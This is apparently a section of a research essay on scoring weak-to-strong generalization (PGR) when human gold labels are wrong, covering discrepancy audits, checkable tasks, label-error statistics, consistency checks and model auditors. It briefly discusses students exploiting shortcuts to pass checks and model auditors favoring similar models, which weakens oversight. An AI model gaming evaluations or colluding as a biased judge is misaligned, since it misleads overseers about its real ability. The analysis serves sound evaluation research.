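EleutherAI's near-perfect scores on three of the ETHICS sets mean different things under these views. If the labels define the right answer, the models had almost nothing left to learn, but if the labels are only evidence of it, the scores don't show how often the workers were right.

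## Ways to score a student without trusting every human label

The most practical way to get a fairer PGR is to have people recheck the test items on which the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling give different answers. Researchers can also use tasks whose answers they can check without annotators, although the answer keys for these tasks contain errors too. Statistical corrections and consistency checks take less work, but they miss mistakes that everyone shares.

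### Why checking only disagreements inflates the score

Suppose a student disagrees with the gold label on 200 of 2,000 yes/no test items, so its measured accuracy is 90%. Experts review those 200 items and find that the gold label is wrong on 70. If the researchers count those 70 answers as right, the student's accuracy rises to 93.5% (1,870 out of 2,000).

The count of 1,870 right answers is too high, because some of the 1,800 items where the student matched the gold label also have wrong labels. The experts check a random 180 of these items and find 2 wrong labels, which implies about 20 among the 1,800. Subtracting these leaves about 1,850 right answers, or 92.5%. The second check also gives the student's repeat rate, which is about 20 out of 90 wrong labels, or 0.22. An audit of the disagreements alone would always give a repeat rate of 0, because it leaves out every item where the student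 matched the label.

Two errors in 180 items give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% confidence interval for the number of wrong labels among the 1,800 runs from about 2 to 71, so the student's true accuracy could be from 90.0% to 93.4%. If the experts checked 720 of the agreed items and found 8 wrong labels, the range would narrow to 91.5% to 93.1%.

Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In its example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers retest the other nine patients with the best available method and correct the older test's result wherever it was wrong, which raises the agreement to 99.5%. But the new test is right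 for only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests were wrong on seven patients who were never retested.

This kind of audit can raise the student's score but never lower it, because it rechecks the student's misses and not its hits. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would raise the score. In the example with 2,000 items, tossing a coin to settle the 200 disagreements would give the student about 95%, more than the experts' verdicts did. Retesting disagreements can show which side is right more often, but not how accurate either one is. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) stays within this limit by reporting that a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of 86 disputed results while leaving every original result unchanged.

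Audits of AI benchmarks often check only the questions a model failed. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks, but on four of them they saw only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Of the 308 errors they classified across all six, 289 were in the answer key, the question or the grading, and 19 were the model's. This is good evidence that the benchmarks understate the model's ability, but it doesn't show by how much, because on those four benchmarks nobody checked the questions the model had passed.

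One of the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark, covers condensed matter theory. The physicists reviewed all 50 of its questions and found 30 flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only 14 of the 50 on every attempt, so the rule used for the other four benchmarks would have missed at least 16 flawed questions. Some of these only lacked an assumption and may still have had the right answer in the key.

### Auditing all three models together

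PGR depends on three accuracies, so correcting only the student's is unfair to the other two models. Suppose the supervisor and the ceiling in the example score 70% and 95% against the gold labels. Of the 90 wrong labels, the supervisor repeats 45 and the ceiling repeats 50. Different audits then give different results:

| What the experts check | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
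| Nothing | 70.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 0.80 |
| Only the student's disagreements with the gold labels | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 0.94 |
| Each model's disagreements, used only for that model's score | 72.3% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 0.86 |
| Every item | 70.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% | 0.92 |

To compute an exact PGR, the experts need to check only the items on which the three models' answers differ, including those where the student matches the gold label. When all three models give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, so the item adds the same amount to each accuracy and cancels out of PGR. In the example, the answers differ on between 500 and 900 of the 2,000 items, and checking a random sample of these would give an estimate of PGR. Estimating the three true accuracies also requires sampling the remaining items.

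As in Nahum and colleagues' audit, the reviewers should not know which answer is the gold label or which model gave each answer. A reviewer who expects the student to be right may otherwise settle close calls in its favor. Reviewers also have to be more accurate than the labels they are correcting. Researchers can test this by mixing in items whose true answers they already know. If the reviewers get 45 out of 50 right, about 10% of their verdicts are probably wrong, compared with 4.5% of the gold labels in the example. Without such a test, a low error count is hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that readers can't tell from the published numbers whether an audit found no problem or looked at the wrong thing.

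Reviewers need a way to mark an item as ambiguous. When a medical test returns unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating its performance twice, counting those results as positive the first time and negative the second. Researchers could likewise calculate PGR more than once, treating a different defensible answer as correct each time.

Discarding problematic items is simpler, but it can change the score even when the model's answers stay the same. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 physics questions they took from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If a model scoring 47.3% had failed all 86 questions, removing them would alone have raised its score to about 82%.

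### Tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can check answers in chess, mathematics, programming and synthetic tasks without relying on annotators' opinions. This removes much of the problem with human labels, but the answer keys, the tests and the software that compares answers can still contain errors.

Answer keys in mathematics can contain many errors, even when experts wrote the questions. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Easier problems probably have fewer errors. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used AI agents to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agents reported major issues in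 13.2% of the mathematics tasks, compared with 25.7% of all tasks. Most of the issues in mathematics were unclear instructions, but over a quarter concerned the evaluation, a category that includes wrong reference answers.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the grading software doesn't recognize it. In one physics question that Ansari and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The answer key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the software gave the model no credit.

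In programming, tests can take the place of human labels. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs and are scored by running tests on the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. In one problem, the tests required a function named get_annotation, a name missing from the problem description. A correct fix that used another name would fail, but a model that had seen the original programmer's fix during training could pass. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. These tests can therefore reward memorizing the human answer, as a wrong gold label does.

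Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. In the engineers' review, the most common fault was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which affected 9.4% of the benchmark.

Both benchmarks involve changes to large software projects, which are harder to test than the short programs in most weak-to-strong experiments. But correct labels do not guarantee a meaningful PGR even for simple programs. Wen and colleagues asked models to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. Their AI agents found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. For programming problems, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. A student could use these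 shortcuts to score well without learning to judge a solution.

Chess has a similar weakness. Engines far stronger than any person can evaluate the moves, but a model can do well on puzzles without understanding much chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a tiny language model that can only solve chess puzzles. It solved beginner-level puzzles better than recent open language models trained on chess, apparently by matching patterns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that general-purpose language models play decently in positions like those they probably saw in training, and much worse in unfamiliar ones.

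In a synthetic task, a program creates each item and its answer, so only a bug can make the gold label wrong. But tasks simple enough for this, such as counting colored shapes, have little in common with judging an essay or a moral argument.

Results on checkable tasks therefore don't reliably predict PGR on tasks of judgment. Burns and colleagues got quite different results on text, chess and human preferences, and EleutherAI found that results varied strongly even among text datasets. Methods don't always transfer between two checkable tasks either. One of Wen and colleagues' two methods failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker there than on mathematics. Unlike a score on human labels, success on a checkable task does show that a method can work without copying annotators' habits.

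Researchers could also use checkable tasks to measure how much human errors distort PGR. They would collect ordinary human labels for one of these tasks and use them as the gold labels throughout the experiment. They would then score the supervisor, student and ceiling once against the human labels and once against the known answers. Some of the necessary data already exists for the task of guessing bloggers' gender, because annotators labeled a test sample.

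### Estimating errors from repeated labels

If several annotators label each item, researchers can estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing any true labels. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The method first treats the most common answer to each item as correct and estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

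This works because accurate annotators agree with each other more often. Suppose that annotators make independent mistakes on yes/no items and are equally accurate on both classes. If annotators *i* and *j* are right with probabilities *p_i* and *p_j*, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p_i* − 1)(2*p_j* − 1)

Three annotators form three pairs, which give three such equations for their three unknown accuracies. If the first two agree on 82% of the items, and each agrees with the third on 74%, then the first two are each right 90% of the time and the third 80%, assuming all three do better than chance.

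The method fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose three annotators all give the same wrong answer on 10% of the items, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest. Each annotator's true accuracy is 81%. Any two of them agree about 84% of the time, which the formula converts to an estimated accuracy of 91%. On the items that all three get wrong, the method would also assign a probability close to 1 to their wrong answer, so it would lower the score of a student that answered correctly.

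Statistical correction is therefore least useful against the systematic errors that distort PGR, because annotators often agree on them. It does remove random errors, which makes PGR more precise, but those errors already cancel out on average. The method also needs several labels per item, which many of the text datasets lack. Xu and colleagues' upper limit on annotators' accuracy holds even when annotators share mistakes, but it doesn't give the accuracy itself.

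Adding the ceiling model as another annotator would make the problem worse. It was trained on the gold labels, so it agrees with them partly because it repeats their mistakes.

Newer methods, including one that Wen and colleagues tested at production scale, allow the error rate to vary from item to item. Their method corrects training labels, but researchers could adapt it to test labels. The strong model's output would then help determine the answers used to score a student built from that same model. The FDA warns that a standard that includes a new test's own result will probably favor that test.

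The FDA also notes that two statistical models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. For PGR, at least one set should allow for annotators making the same mistakes.

### Consistency checks

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. It should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

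"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should leave the evaluation the same, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for positions that confuse the engine found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

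For yes/no items, consistency checks set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose 2,000 items form 1,000 pairs, and the two questions in each pair must have the same answer. If a student gives different answers within 60 pairs, it is wrong on exactly one item in each of them, so its accuracy is at most 97%. Its accuracy could be far lower, because both answers in a consistent pair may be wrong. A model that answers "yes" to everything would pass all 1,000 checks. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a PGR from consistency checks alone.

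Consistency may still be useful evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues' follow-up to the forecasting tests, found that more consistent models tended to forecast more accurately. But consistency is weaker evidence once training rewards it. One method from Wen and colleagues' agents, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards a student for preferring the same response when the order of the two responses is reversed. A student trained this way will tend to pass that check whether or not its preferences are right.

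### Strong models as auditors

Language models can review far more items than people can, and Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones. Models are already good at finding candidates for review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed and led to the June corrections.

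Their verdicts are less reliable. Wang and colleagues' auditor found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for AI agents, had fixed independently. Of the auditor's 24 findings, 58% closely matched one of the maintainers' fixes, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while the engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both reviewed only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither figure includes faults that the filter missed.

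A model auditor that resembles the student adds another bias. Suppose such an auditor reviews the 200 disagreements in the earlier example. It correctly agrees with the student on the 70 items with wrong gold labels, but it also agrees on 40 of the 130 items where the student is wrong, because the two models make the same mistakes. The student's measured accuracy would be 95.5%, which is 3 points too high. Checking the items where the student matches the gold label would not help if the auditor also shared the student's mistakes there, and an auditor identical to the student would score it at 100%.

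The student and the ceiling are copies of the same large model, so an auditor that favors the student will probably favor the ceiling too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that model judges favor models similar to themselves. When the student is below the ceiling, this moves PGR toward 1. If the student has recovered 5 points of a 10-point gap, and the auditor adds 3 points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

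Using an auditor from a different developer may reduce this bias, but models trained on much the same human writing can still share misconceptions. It is safer to have models find evidence that people can check, such as the sentence in a passage that answers a question, and let people make the final judgment. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items the auditor did not flag.

### What a weak-to-strong paper should report

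These details would let readers judge how far label errors could have changed a result:

- The accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling, and the size of the test set, alongside PGR.
- Where the gold labels came from, and how many people labeled each item.
- How many items reviewers checked, how they chose them, and how many were mislabeled or ambiguous. Items on which the three models agreed should have separate figures.
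- Each model's repeat rate.
- PGR against both the original and the corrected labels, with confidence intervals and a range for ambiguous items.
- What the reviewers could see, and whether any model auditor was related to the student.
- How often the researchers scored methods against gold labels during development, and the final result on items they had not used before.
- Every model's answer to every test item, so that others can recalculate PGR when someone corrects more labels.
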